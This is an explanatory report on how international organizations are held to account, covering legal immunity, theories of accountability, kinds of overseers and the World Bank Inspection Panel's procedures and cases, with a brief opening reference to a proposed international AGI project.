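# Inspection panels, ombudsmen and parliamentary assemblies as oversight of international bodies

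## International organizations and the bodies that oversee them

An international organization is a body that states create through a treaty or similar act, with its own organs and staff. Familiar examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund; a few hundred others manage fisheries, coordinate weather forecasts or lend to poor countries. These organizations can do harm, as when a development bank pays for a dam that floods a village, peacekeepers bring a disease with them, or a department loses money to fraud or drives out the employee who reported it. Over several decades, states have set up overseers for such cases. An overseer is any person or body whose task is to examine an organization's conduct, whether or not it can impose anything afterwards. Overseers range from courts to bodies that can do little more than write a report.

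A recent proposal for a joint AI project has made oversight of international bodies more urgent. The project would be an international organization that develops the most advanced AI on behalf of several states. It might hold decisive AI capability, meaning AI so far ahead of what others have that its holder could prevail over their resistance. Forethought's research note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), recommends training runs large enough to put the project "decisively ahead" of its competitors. Governments have so far discussed something more modest. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France, asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards for the most advanced AI and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World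 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

### Treaty, governing body, secretariat

Most international organizations have the same basic structure. States negotiate a founding treaty, such as a charter, constitution or articles of agreement, which sets out the organization's purposes, powers and organs. Member states make decisions in a governing body, such as a board, council or general assembly. Voting rules vary. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, while votes at the World Bank largely follow each state's shareholding. The permanent staff and their head, known as the secretariat or management, do the daily work. Many governing bodies meet only a few times a year, and the secretariat writes most of the papers they vote on.

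The treaty usually also makes the organization a legal person, able to sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits in its own name. The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts rules of international law. Its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) define an international organization as one that is established by a treaty or other instrument under international law and has its own international legal personality.

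In 2023 the Commission's drafting committee added a further element, at least one organ "capable of expressing a will distinct from that of its members". Paparinskis (2023), the committee's chair, reported in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties* that the wording was a compromise. Some members found "will" and "distinct" too vague and thought legal personality was enough, while others thought legal personality follows from having a distinct will.

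This legal dispute matters for oversight. If an organization were only its members acting together, each country's parliament and courts could deal with their own government's share of whatever went wrong. That does not work when the organization decides for itself, because a government that lost the vote, or paid no attention to it, can truthfully tell its parliament that the decision was the organization's.

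### Why the usual domestic checks are weak

Citizens do not elect the secretariat of an international organization. They elect national governments (where there are elections), governments appoint delegates, and the delegates supervise the head of the secretariat, who runs the staff. A delegate's vote on a dam abroad is unlikely to decide an election about taxes and hospitals. The people living beside the dam may be in an even worse position, since their own government probably asked for the loan to build it. The European Union is a partial exception because its citizens directly elect the European Parliament.

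Whether this amounts to a lack of accountability depends on who should judge. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, described a dispute in which the World Bank and its critics judge accountability by different standards. Bank officials point out that they answer to their supervisors and ultimately to the states that gave them their powers, while the non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that criticise them seem to answer to no one. The NGOs reply that the Bank does not answer to the people its policies affect. Both descriptions can be true, and political scientists have built rival theories of the "accountability gap" on this difference.

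People usually cannot sue international organizations because the organizations have legal immunity. The Convention on Privileges and Immunities (United Nations, 1946) gives the United Nations immunity from "every form of legal process" except where it expressly waives it in a particular case, and the treaties of many other organizations contain the same phrase. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), written for the International Law Commission, identifies immunity as the main obstacle for private parties who want to sue an organization in a national court. Lawyers mostly read the phrase as granting absolute immunity, which also blocks the enforcement of judgments, but some national courts have read it more narrowly and heard cases. Development banks are the main exception, as their treaties generally specify where people may sue them.

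A serious argument for immunity is that judges in one country, especially the one where an organization has its headquarters, should not be able to steer a body that belongs to many countries. But immunity can leave people harmed by an organization with nowhere else to bring a claim. When Haitians sued the UN in the United States over a cholera outbreak that experts had linked to its peacekeepers, the courts dismissed the case on grounds of immunity without deciding whether the UN had done wrong.

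Immunity has not always been so broad. The founding treaty of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, protected the League's officials and property but did not give the League immunity from lawsuits. Reinisch recounts that the League gained that immunity only through a 1926 agreement with Switzerland, its host. The Commission is now trying to attach a condition to modern immunity. It adopted a set of draft guidelines on first reading in May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026).

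Under those guidelines, states are to respect immunity, but organizations that have it must provide appropriate ways of settling disputes with private parties. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explained for the drafting committee that these might include arbitration, a staff tribunal or even an ombudsperson, and that whatever the organization offers must be effective. But the guidelines are recommendations, and the committee deliberately did not require organizations to settle every dispute.

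Finally, international organizations largely lack a domestic government's dedicated press and opposition. National newspapers cover the UN and the World Bank mostly for readers who want to know what their own government did there. A parliamentary opposition gains votes by exposing the government's failures, but the states on a governing body that are best placed to expose a failure have often voted for the policy that led to it. Specialist NGOs provide some of the missing scrutiny. They depend heavily on what the organization publishes or insiders leak, because immunity treaties usually protect its archives and a national court cannot simply order it to hand over a file.

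### What accountability consists of

Accountability is a relationship in which one party has the right to judge another's conduct against a standard, obtain the information needed to do so, and impose a sanction. This definition follows Grant and Keohane, who add that both parties must broadly accept the standard and each other's role.

Suppose a development bank's rules require its staff to consult villagers before it finances a dam that will flood their land. That rule is the standard. An investigator who can read the project file and interview the villagers has the information, and a board that can suspend the loan or discipline the manager has the sanction. Oversight requires all three, though different people may hold them. Here, the investigator can find the breach but has to rely on the board to act on it.

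Many oversight bodies have only some of the powers needed to hold someone to account. For example, UN boards of inquiry review serious incidents in peacekeeping missions to establish what happened, look for gaps in procedure and recommend corrections. Reinisch notes that they do not determine compensation, legal liability or discipline. Their reports are confidential, although the Secretary-General regularly releases summaries. A board of inquiry therefore provides useful oversight but cannot hold anyone to account by itself.

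A state that uses force against another may restrain it, but Grant and Keohane do not count that as accountability, because force requires no agreed standard and no recognised right to judge. The distinction matters for organizations that depend on a few rich members, since a threat from one of them may stop a secretariat from doing its job as easily as from abusing its power.

### The kinds of overseer

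A complaint panel is a standing body that investigates claims by outsiders that an organization broke its own rules and harmed them. The World Bank created the first prominent one, its Inspection Panel, in 1993. The main regional development banks followed, and an international network of such bodies now has more than 20 members. An ombudsman is an independent official who examines complaints and recommends remedies but usually cannot impose them. An administrative tribunal is a court that hears employment disputes between international organizations and their staff, who generally cannot take those disputes to national courts. An international parliamentary assembly consists of parliamentarians from several countries and is attached to an international organization. The other overseers are auditors, investigators and the states that fund the organizations.

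| Overseer | Whom it mainly serves | To whom it usually reports | What it can usually issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint panel | Outsiders harmed by a project | Governing body | Findings |
| Internal auditors and investigators | Management and member states | Head of the organization, often also the governing body | Findings and recommendations |
| External auditors | Member states | Governing body | Audit opinions and recommendations |
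| Ombudsman | Outsiders or staff, depending on the office | A parliament, the governing body or the head of the organization | Recommendations |
| Administrative tribunal | Staff | No superior in individual cases; the governing body usually controls its statute | Binding judgments |
| International parliamentary assembly | The public | Its own plenary; members also have ties to national parliaments | Mostly reports and resolutions |
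| Member states as funders | Member states and their taxpayers | National governments and parliaments | Conditions on money, or refusal to pay |

The middle two columns often do not match. A complaint panel may exist for villagers affected by a dam, yet report to the board that approved it. Investigators who look into a senior official may need that official's superior to act on their findings. Such oversight can still be genuine, since a board may well want to know what its staff have been hiding from it. But the mismatch makes an overseer's independence hard to judge from its mandate alone.

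### Before or after, findings or orders

Some controls operate before a decision takes effect. Grant and Keohane call these checks and balances, meaning that an action needs the consent of several actors with different interests, as when a president can veto a bill. They use "accountability" only for controls that come afterwards, such as impeachment. In an international organization, the board votes on a loan beforehand, and a complaint panel investigates the project once it is finished. Budgets can allow both kinds of control, because states vote the money in advance and auditors later examine how the organization spent it.

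Controls that operate after the event can also prevent harm, because an official who expects an investigation may behave better from the start. But this deterrence works only if the official thinks that discovery is likely and will have unpleasant consequences. It also does nothing for harm that has already happened and cannot be undone. A panel that reports five years after a reservoir has flooded villagers' fields can help them win compensation, and perhaps protect the next village, but it cannot restore the fields.

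Oversight bodies also differ in whether they can issue binding orders. An administrative tribunal can order an organization to pay a dismissed employee. Complaint panels assess whether an organization complied with its own policies, but Reinisch observes that they have no real power to adjudicate, so someone else must decide what to do about their findings.

Findings can still contribute to later lawsuits. Reports on the Srebrenica massacre and the Haitian cholera outbreak fed into suits against those the claimants held responsible, although immunity blocked claims against the UN. Inquiries rarely lead directly to payment. Reinisch cites a 2009 UN board of inquiry into incidents in Gaza, after which Israel paid the UN $10.5 million for damage to its facilities and injuries to its staff. That payment compensated an organization for harm done by a state, so it is a weak precedent for outsiders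 with claims against an organization.

### Five questions for any overseer

An oversight body's official name is a poor guide to what it can do. Five questions allow a fairer comparison, even between bodies as different as a staff court and a parliamentary assembly.

1. Who can trigger it? The World Bank's panel takes complaints from groups of people whom a project has harmed. UN fact-finding missions and boards of inquiry offer private parties no such direct access, so a victim has to wait for an official to open one.

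2. What information can it obtain? An overseer may have a right to see files, question staff and visit sites, or it may have to work from what management hands over. Confidential material is the hard case, because those who hold it can also decide that an awkward document is too sensitive to share.

3. What can it impose? The possible answers run from publishing a critical report, through recommending a remedy or cutting a budget, to issuing an order that the organization must obey. Formal power and practical effect can diverge here: an organization may act on a recommendation that embarrasses it and drag its feet over a judgment.

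4. How long does it take? UN boards of inquiry are supposed to finish within 90 days and seldom do, according to an inspection by the UN's own oversight office that Reinisch cites. Delay matters more in some cases than in others. A late audit may still recover money, while a late ruling may reach an employee who has long since found other work.

5. Who can overrule or abolish it? The World Bank's Executive Directors, who sit as its board, created the Inspection Panel by resolution and in 2020 folded it into a larger accountability mechanism. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has replaced its complaint body twice. Such changes may well be improvements, and a body that nobody could reform would bring its own dangers. But a panel that owes its existence to a board resolution has reason to think about the board's patience when it decides how hard to press.

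## Why political scientists find international organizations hard to hold to account

The World Bank and its critics disagree about who has the right to judge the Bank. Grant and Keohane trace that dispute to two older ideas about what makes power legitimate, which they call the participation model and the delegation model.

### Those affected, or those who granted the power

The participation model entitles the people affected by a decision to judge whoever made it, while the delegation model gives that right to those who granted the power. States created the World Bank, fund it and control its board through weighted votes, so under the delegation model the Bank should answer to them. Grant and Keohane cite Joseph Stiglitz, a chief economist of the Bank who had to resign after severely antagonising the US government. They write that this is as it should be under the delegation model. Under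 the participation model, the US Treasury's displeasure would count for much less than the opinion of people in borrowing countries.

The delegation model has two versions. In one, the organization is an agent, which is supposed to do what the principal, the party that granted the power, wants. In the other, it is a trustee, which has to carry out the duties of its office and may need to defy those who appointed it, as a judge sometimes does. If a large shareholder asks a secretariat to soften a critical report and the secretariat refuses, it has failed as an agent but done well as a trustee.

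In a democracy, the distinction between those who grant power and those affected by it rarely causes trouble, because voters are both, and elections let them judge in both roles. The world as a whole has no equivalent public. If being affected were enough to earn a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. Grant and Keohane also cite a 1990s survey of 70 countries in which only 15 percent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. They therefore regard proposals for a directly elected global assembly as premature.

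### Seven mechanisms already in use

Grant and Keohane identify seven ways in which someone in world politics can already make a power-holder pay for misconduct.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | What it can cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organization | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or the head's job | The executive boards of the World Bank and IMF |
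| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | States withholding their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or criminal penalties | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or its price | Lenders refusing to finance developing countries in a financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organizations | Cooperation and support | An independent body checking Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
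| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Damage to US influence abroad from acting alone |

The Greenpeace case shows how peer accountability can work without formal authority. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, claiming it held 5,000 tons of oil. An independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's far lower estimate. Nobody could fine Greenpeace, but a campaign group that raises too many false alarms loses the trust of the press, its donors and other groups.

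Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation. Market, peer and reputational accountability let outsiders take part, though these are more likely to be bondholders or rival organizations than villagers. All seven require power of some kind. A rich state can cause a budget crisis by withholding its dues, but a poor state that does so has little effect on the budget. Accountability can also have bad side effects. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank, after years of criticism over large dams, to avoid building any more, including those that would have done some good.

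### What gets lost between the voter and the secretariat

In principle, a chain of delegation links voters in a democracy to an international organization's secretariat through their parliament, their government and the organization's governing body. Control is supposed to pass down this chain and information back up, but some of both is lost at every link.

1. **Voters and parliament.** Elections rarely turn on what international organizations do. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, noted that the five issues of most concern in most West European democracies were health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation. None was primarily the European Union's business. A candidate who promises closer scrutiny of Brussels therefore gains few votes, and one who promises closer scrutiny of a fisheries commission probably gains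 none.

2. **Parliament and government.** Ministers and diplomats negotiate, often in private, and tell parliament about it later. By then other states have agreed to the text, and parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it. Moravcsik, who is fairly relaxed about the EU, concedes that national parliaments' real influence over its policies varies greatly from country to country.

3. **Government and governing body.** A government can tell its delegate how to vote, but it cannot tell the others. If the meeting is closed, parliament may never learn whether the delegate fought for the national position or gave it up early in exchange for something else. Small states have a further problem, since a delegate who covers several organizations with one or two assistants can hardly read every project file.

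4. **Governing body and secretariat.** Staff run the projects and know far more about them than the delegates do. They also have to make many decisions that no delegate will ever see.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that even in a modern democracy, officials do a great deal that no voter has approved in any meaningful sense. International organizations lengthen the chain of delegation between voters and officials, and at some point the popular will's effect on how officials use their power becomes "merely nominal".

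Small losses of information add up quickly. If people at each of the four links between the secretariat and voters pass on four fifths of the problems they learn about, voters hear about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or roughly 41 percent, of the problems the secretariat knows about. The real figure is unknown, and the losses are unlikely to be random, because people are most tempted to hold back news that would embarrass them, which is the news an overseer most needs.

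### When the principals disagree

A secretariat would be hard to hold to account even if it worked for a single government, and it works for many governments that want different things. Grant and Keohane note that people judge international organizations by three standards at once: whether they serve their members' interests, whether they pursue the purposes in their founding treaties, and whether they meet changing ideas about benefit and harm. An official accused of failing by one standard can often point to success by another.

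Disagreement among member states also makes sanctions harder to impose. If a board of 24 states with equal votes needs a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, to overrule the secretariat, nine states that like what the secretariat did can protect it from the other 15. States also have a reason to leave monitoring to others, because a state that investigates carefully pays for the work alone but shares the benefit with everyone else.

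Disagreement among member states can help uncover failures in an international organization. States that distrust each other have a motive to look for favouritism in the secretariat and publicise it. Grant and Keohane think information may be the easiest part of accountability to obtain in world politics, partly because so many parties are at odds. They see sanctions as the weak point, because only the powerful can impose them. Divided members may learn a good deal about a failure and still be unable to agree on a punishment.

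### Is control by governments enough?

Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, doubted that international organizations could ever be democratic. Citizens already find it hard to control their own country's foreign policy, he argued, so they have little reason to expect more influence over a body that many countries share. Moravcsik replies that Dahl and other critics compare the EU with an ideal democracy when they should compare it with real ones. Real democracies deliberately keep some decisions away from voters and leave them to regulators, courts and central banks, because most people lack the time to study drug safety, majorities can mistreat minorities, and well-organised lobbies can capture a legislature.

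Moravcsik found that the EU does well by that standard. National governments constantly instructed their officials in the EU's Council of Ministers and could recall them at will. A law needed between 70 and 100 percent of the Council's weighted votes, depending on the subject, and the European Parliament and national administrations also had roles. The EU could raise no more than about 1.3 percent of GDP and had no police or army. Its officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking and constitutional law, where most advanced democracies also limit political control. He made an exception for the European Central Bank, which was more independent of politicians than any national central bank he knew of.

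In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that international organizations can improve democracy in their member countries. These organizations may restrain special interests, protect individual rights and raise the quality of public debate. For example, a trade agreement can help a government resist an industry that wants protection at consumers' expense.

Moravcsik's case is persuasive for the EU of 2004, but he was sceptical about extending it to other organizations. His argument depends on member states that are influential, democratic and technically competent, and many members of the UN or the World Bank are not. His evidence also concerns whether policy broadly follows what the public wants. An organization whose policies have wide support can still fund a project that floods a village, or employ a corrupt procurement officer. High voting thresholds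 make a bad law hard to pass, but equally hard to repeal.

### Powerful states as the larger problem

Grant and Keohane disagree with the critics and think international organizations are among the most accountable actors in world politics, certainly more so than powerful states. An organization has a board that can dismiss its head and funders that can cut its budget. A great power doesn't depend on subsidies, and if it is a democracy it answers to its own citizens, who may care little about what it does to foreigners. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its attack on Iraq was legitimate, but the attack went ahead. The World Trade Organization is the main exception, because it can rule against its most powerful members.

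They also cite a 2003 comparison by the One World Trust, which scored five international organizations, six companies and seven NGOs on eight criteria, including members' control, complaint procedures and access to information. The three groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly. Eighteen organizations are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result does not support the idea that international organizations are less accountable than companies or NGOs.

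If international organizations answer mainly to powerful states, strengthening that accountability may not help anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's research on the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which found that the Fund applied its lending standards inconsistently and systematically relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Closer supervision by the Fund's board would be unlikely to correct this, because those patrons sit on the board.

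### A standard that does not require global democracy

Buchanan and Keohane ask when an international organization deserves support, given that world elections are not possible. They reject three simple answers. Consent by states is too weak a test, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democracies is better, but it leaves out people who live outside democracies, and a small democracy has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization. Global democracy would require a global public, which does not exist.

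Their own standard has three parts. First, democracies that respect rights should continue to consent to the organization. Second, the organization should meet three substantive tests:

- it does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights;
- it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better;
- its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and stated goals.

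Third, an international organization should give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets the other tests, and to challenge the terms on which it is accountable, including who gets to judge. These tests are matters of degree, and an organization that falls short on one may still deserve support if the alternatives are grim.

The third part is the most useful for designing oversight, because outsiders can rarely observe the others directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer who cannot judge the engine but can notice that the seller refuses to let a mechanic look at it. Likewise, outsiders have reason to presume the worst of an organization that persistently withholds information. Publishing documents is not enough. The information must reach the people entitled to judge, in a form they can understand and without too much expense or effort, and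 those people must want to use it.

Political scientists expect NGOs to do most of the monitoring and national legislatures to do most of the punishing. Having many separate monitors gives officials a reason to behave well even when no single outsider knows much, because officials cannot know which group holds which evidence or when someone will put it together.

The used-car argument is weaker when an honest organization would also refuse inspection. Even a well-run weapons inspectorate may have to conceal what it knows about a bomb design, so outsiders can infer little from its refusal. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, for example by encouraging negotiators to posture for domestic audiences. They treat transparency as a strong presumption that good reasons can rebut, which leaves the difficult question of who examines those reasons.

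### When organizations adopt oversight, and whether it works

Many international organizations have set up internal oversight offices, and researchers have asked why. Grigorescu (2010), in *The spread of bureaucratic oversight mechanisms across intergovernmental organizations*, showed that formal connections between organizations help the practice spread, according to E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations*. Sommerer and Tallberg (2018), in *Diffusion Across International Organizations*, examined the spread of arrangements that let NGOs and other non-state groups take part in an organization's work. They also treat links between organizations as pathways for imitation.

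A rise in the number of oversight offices does not necessarily mean that they work well. One organization may copy another's office because it works well or because having one has become normal, and the number rises in either case.

The oversight bodies that states agree to create may also be weak by design. Grigorescu (2008), in *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations*, found that many internal oversight offices lacked independence from the top administrators they were supposed to watch. This was partly because negotiators started from a flawed domestic model, but states and the organizations' own officials then intentionally weakened the offices further. This is a problem for the delegation model, which assumes that states want a well-supervised secretariat, because some states evidently preferred weaker oversight.

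*The scope of accountability of international organisations* sets out a broader theory in which the exercise of power, the design of the institution and the amount of public attention it attracts affect which kinds of accountability an organization can provide. These kinds may conflict. For instance, a bank that tightens loan conditions to reassure its largest shareholders may anger the people who have to live with those conditions.

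Other research looks for accountability outside the organizations. *Guarding the guards* (Hirschmann, 2018) introduced the term "pluralist accountability" for cases in which traditional oversight fails and third parties, such as courts, NGOs or regional organizations, step in. Hirschmann's later book, *Accountability in Global Governance* (2020), found that these third parties are often more effective than the member states or the organizations themselves.

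The cases in *Accountability in Global Governance* cover UN-mandated operations in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Kosovo, the austerity policies of the EU Troika, and public-private health partnerships in India. The Troika, made up of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, set the terms of loans to indebted eurozone countries. The alleged abuses ranged from human trafficking and the treatment of detainees to clinical trials without proper consent. Competition and the vulnerability of those involved to human rights demands shaped whether outside accountability developed. These detailed cases can show how outsiders succeed, but there are too few of them to estimate how often that happens.

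Pluralist accountability largely failed to develop in health. *Pluralist Accountability in Global Health Governance* attributes this partly to a politicised setting that gave potential critics little incentive to act. The organizations running the programmes also faced a moral dilemma, and they adopted a strong opposing norm that made them invulnerable to human rights demands. The parties never agreed on what those organizations should be accountable for.

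## How the World Bank Inspection Panel handles complaints

The World Bank's Inspection Panel partly applies the participation model of accountability. People who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or soon will, can ask the Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. But they have no say in the findings, and the Bank's Board decides how to respond.

The Panel handles complaints only about the two parts of the World Bank Group that lend to governments. A separate watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), covers the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures private investors against political risk. In June 2026 the Group's boards voted to merge the Panel and the CAO. Two weeks later, the IFC's board overruled the CAO on a major case.

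### The Narmada dam and the creation of the Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for Sardar Sarovar, a dam and canal scheme on the Narmada river. The reservoir would flood the homes of at least 100,000 people. Villagers organised against the scheme through Narmada Bachao Andolan, the Save the Narmada Movement, and foreign NGOs took their case to the governments that fund the Bank. In 1991 the Bank's president asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review.

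Morse reported in June 1992 that the Bank and India had not properly considered the environmental effects, and that India could not adequately resettle everyone under the circumstances at the time. He advised the Bank to step back from the project. The Board voted that October to continue, subject to conditions. In March 1993, shortly before the deadline for meeting them, India gave up the rest of the loan, and it later finished the dam without the Bank.

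The Morse review happened only because the protests had grown too large to ignore. On 22 September 1993 the Board created the Inspection Panel, a permanent body that later complainants could turn to. *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger*, a Bretton Woods Project article by Dustin Schäfer of the German NGO Urgewald, describes the Panel as a concession that communities extracted from the Bank and that the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted.

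### Who can complain

Under the World Bank's current resolution on the Panel (2025), the Panel accepts complaints from any two or more people in the borrowing country who share a concern about a project. A local representative can act for them, but a foreign one can do so only if the complainants say they cannot find suitable representation locally and the Board agrees. A single Board member can also ask for an investigation in special cases, and the full Board can order one at any time. The Panel keeps complainants' names confidential if they ask, according to its *Operating Procedures* (2025).

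The Panel hears only complaints about the Bank. If a contractor building a road for the government dumps rubble in a stream, the Panel cannot hear a complaint about the contractor, but it can hear one alleging that Bank staff failed to check whether the government was meeting its environmental obligations under the loan. Complainants must first raise the problem with the Bank's management. Complaints about procurement go elsewhere. For projects approved since September 2020, the Panel accepts complaints until 15 months after the loan closes.

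The Bank's president nominates the Panel's three members, and the Board appoints them for a single five-year term. They cannot work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so they have no future job there to protect. Only the Board can remove them, and only for cause. But the president also heads the management they investigate, which gives management some influence over who joins the Panel.

### From complaint to action plan

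The procedure has eight main steps:

1. The Panel decides whether to register the complaint, and informs the Board and the Bank's president.
2. Management has 21 business days to respond. It can argue that it followed the rules, admit serious failures and promise to correct them, or attribute the failures wholly or partly to the borrower or other outside causes.
3. The Panel has another 21 business days to decide whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate.
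4. The Board decides whether to authorise the investigation.
5. The complainants and the borrowing government have up to 30 business days to decide whether to try dispute resolution instead.
6. If they decline, or their talks fail, the Panel investigates and reports its findings to the Board.
7. Management has six weeks to propose an action plan, which the Board considers.
8. In some cases, the Panel verifies whether management has carried out the plan.

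The fixed deadlines total just under five months, excluding the investigation, for which the Panel sets its own timetable. Carrying out the action plan can take far longer. In September 2021, the Panel registered a complaint about a coastal project in Togo, and management was still implementing the resulting plan in March 2026, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (2026). This draft report, by two outside experts engaged by the Group's boards to advise on the merger, is the most thorough recent assessment of the Panel.

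In the fourth step, the Board must authorise an investigation if the Panel recommends one. It may not judge the merits of the complaint and may discuss only a short list of technical criteria. The Board adopted this rule in 1999, after several years in which directors argued over the substance of complaints that no one had yet investigated. Technical criteria can still cause disputes. The World Bank Group Task Force reports that management recently challenged the Panel's decisions to admit two complaints, one that crossed a border and one whose complainants had not contacted management within the required time.

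The Board added dispute resolution in 2020. A separate Dispute Resolution Service mediates between the complainants and the government for up to 12 months, or 18 with an extension. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. This may suit complainants who want a remedy, such as a new house, more than a report. But the Bank may learn nothing about its own mistakes, and failed talks can delay an investigation by up to 18 months.

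### What the Panel can find out and what it can say

During an investigation, the Panel has access to all pertinent Bank records and all staff who may have relevant information, which is a strong power by the standards of international oversight. Its access is weaker outside the Bank, since it needs the borrowing country's consent to inspect a project in that country. While the investigation is under way, the Panel must also keep a low profile and decline to discuss the substance of the case with the press.

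The resolution also limits what counts as harm. The Panel compares people's situation with what it would have been without the project, and considers only harm that resulted at least partly from a serious failure by the Bank. If a project floods a farmer's field because the Bank ignored its resettlement policy, the loss counts. Failure to build a promised clinic in the farmer's village doesn't, because it leaves the village no worse off than before.

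The Panel's report contains findings but no recommendations. Management, whose conduct the Panel has criticised, writes the action plan. Management must consult the affected people and agree with the government on anything that requires the government's help. The Panel may tell the Board whether the consultation was adequate, but the Board may not ask for the Panel's opinion on most of the rest of the plan. In higher-risk cases, the Panel can propose to verify that the plan is implemented. It has had this power only since 2020, and the World Bank Group Task Force considers it weaker than the equivalent powers at comparable banks.

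### Arun III, Qinghai and the Uganda road

The Panel's first complaint came from Nepal in October 1994 and concerned Arun III, a planned 201-megawatt hydroelectric dam in a remote valley. The complainants argued that the Bank had neglected cheaper alternatives and had broken its policies on the environment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. The Board authorised an investigation in February 1995, and the Panel reported serious shortcomings in June. In August, James Wolfensohn, the Bank's new president, withdrew the Bank's support. The Panel's criticism contributed to his decision, as did doubts about whether Nepal could afford and manage such a large project. The withdrawal also had drawbacks for Nepal, which later endured years of long power cuts.

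In June 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet, an NGO in Washington, complained about a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers in China's Qinghai province to land that Tibetan and Mongolian herders used. People in the area could not complain safely, and people disagreed about whether a foreign group could act for them. The Board avoided the question by ordering an investigation itself. In April 2000 the Panel found that management had broken several policies, including by placing the project in too lenient an environmental category. Directors could not agree on management's plan for further studies, and in July China withdrew its request for $40 million from the Bank and said it would use its own money.

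People living along a road project in western Uganda reported that construction workers had sexually abused girls. The Panel received complaints in December 2014 and September 2015. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, before the Panel had finished its work. In its August 2016 report, the Panel concluded that the Bank had failed to prepare for the risks of bringing a large workforce into a poor rural area and had supervised the contractor badly. The Bank then created a task force on gender-based violence and began to screen projects for this risk, so the case probably helped people near later projects more than it helped the girls.

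The Bank's involvement ended early in all three cases, but the effect on the people who had complained varied. Cancelling Arun III before construction prevented the harm they feared. In Qinghai, China's withdrawal removed the project from the Bank's rules and the Panel's oversight. In Uganda, the cancellation came too late to prevent the abuse. Complaints have the most influence early on, when the borrower still needs the money and the Bank can still change the design. The Panel accepts complaints about projects that the Board has not yet approved, but people who live near a planned project may not hear about it until construction begins.

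### How many people complain, and what they get

The Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Of these complaints, 52 came from Africa. The total averages about six complaints a year across all of the Bank's lending to governments, and only a minority led to a full investigation. By contrast, the Grievance Redress Service, which the Bank's management has run since 2016, handles hundreds of complaints a year.

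Such a low number doesn't show that the Bank rarely harms anyone, because many people do not know that the Bank is financing a project near them, and borrowers have no duty to tell them that the Panel exists. Poor literacy and lack of internet access also make it harder to complain. The World Bank Group Task Force's account of these obstacles draws on *Accountability in Action or Inaction?*, a 2025 study by the NGO Accountability Counsel that examined how well mechanisms like the Panel deliver remedy.

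People who get a favourable finding may still receive little. The Panel cannot pay compensation or order anyone else to pay it. The task force found that management had acted after many of the Panel's findings, but one complainant told it that the resulting plan had not addressed the communities' most important concerns, and NGOs had told it the same. In Bolivia, the Panel found that a road project had caused harm because management failed to follow its own policies. Communities there say they have still received no redress, according to *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*, an article by the Bank Information Center, a Washington NGO that monitors the Bank.

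The Panel's findings have had a clearer influence on the Bank itself. The World Bank Group Task Force credits several cases with improving how the Bank manages environmental and social risks, and some managers the Panel has investigated acknowledged the quality of its work. The task force based these conclusions on interviews and a small sample of cases, without a formal evaluation, and its members had worked with these mechanisms before.

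### Should the Panel be a last resort?

The task force concluded that the Panel was doing its job well but that its mandate had fallen behind those of similar bodies at comparable development banks. Those bodies make recommendations when they find a breach and have more power to check what happens next. The Panel also needs the Board's permission to investigate, and its rules for admitting complaints are more complex and restrictive than those of its peers. An external review recommended simplifying these rules in 2024, but the Board left them largely unchanged in its 2025 resolution.

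The Panel defends the restrictions because it regards itself as a mechanism of "last resort". It argues that cases the Grievance Redress Service now handles could overwhelm it if complainants no longer had to go to management first. This is a reasonable concern for a body with about ten staff, and management can often fix problems such as a leaking drain or a late payment faster than an investigator can report on them.

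The World Bank Group Task Force disagrees. It points out that complainants can already leave other grievance procedures at any time, so they do not have to exhaust them. Most comparable mechanisms no longer treat an investigation as a last resort, with the partial exception of the one at the Asian Development Bank. The Task Force also sees the Grievance Redress Service's large caseload as evidence that many people are willing to work with management and would continue to do so if the Panel were easier to reach.

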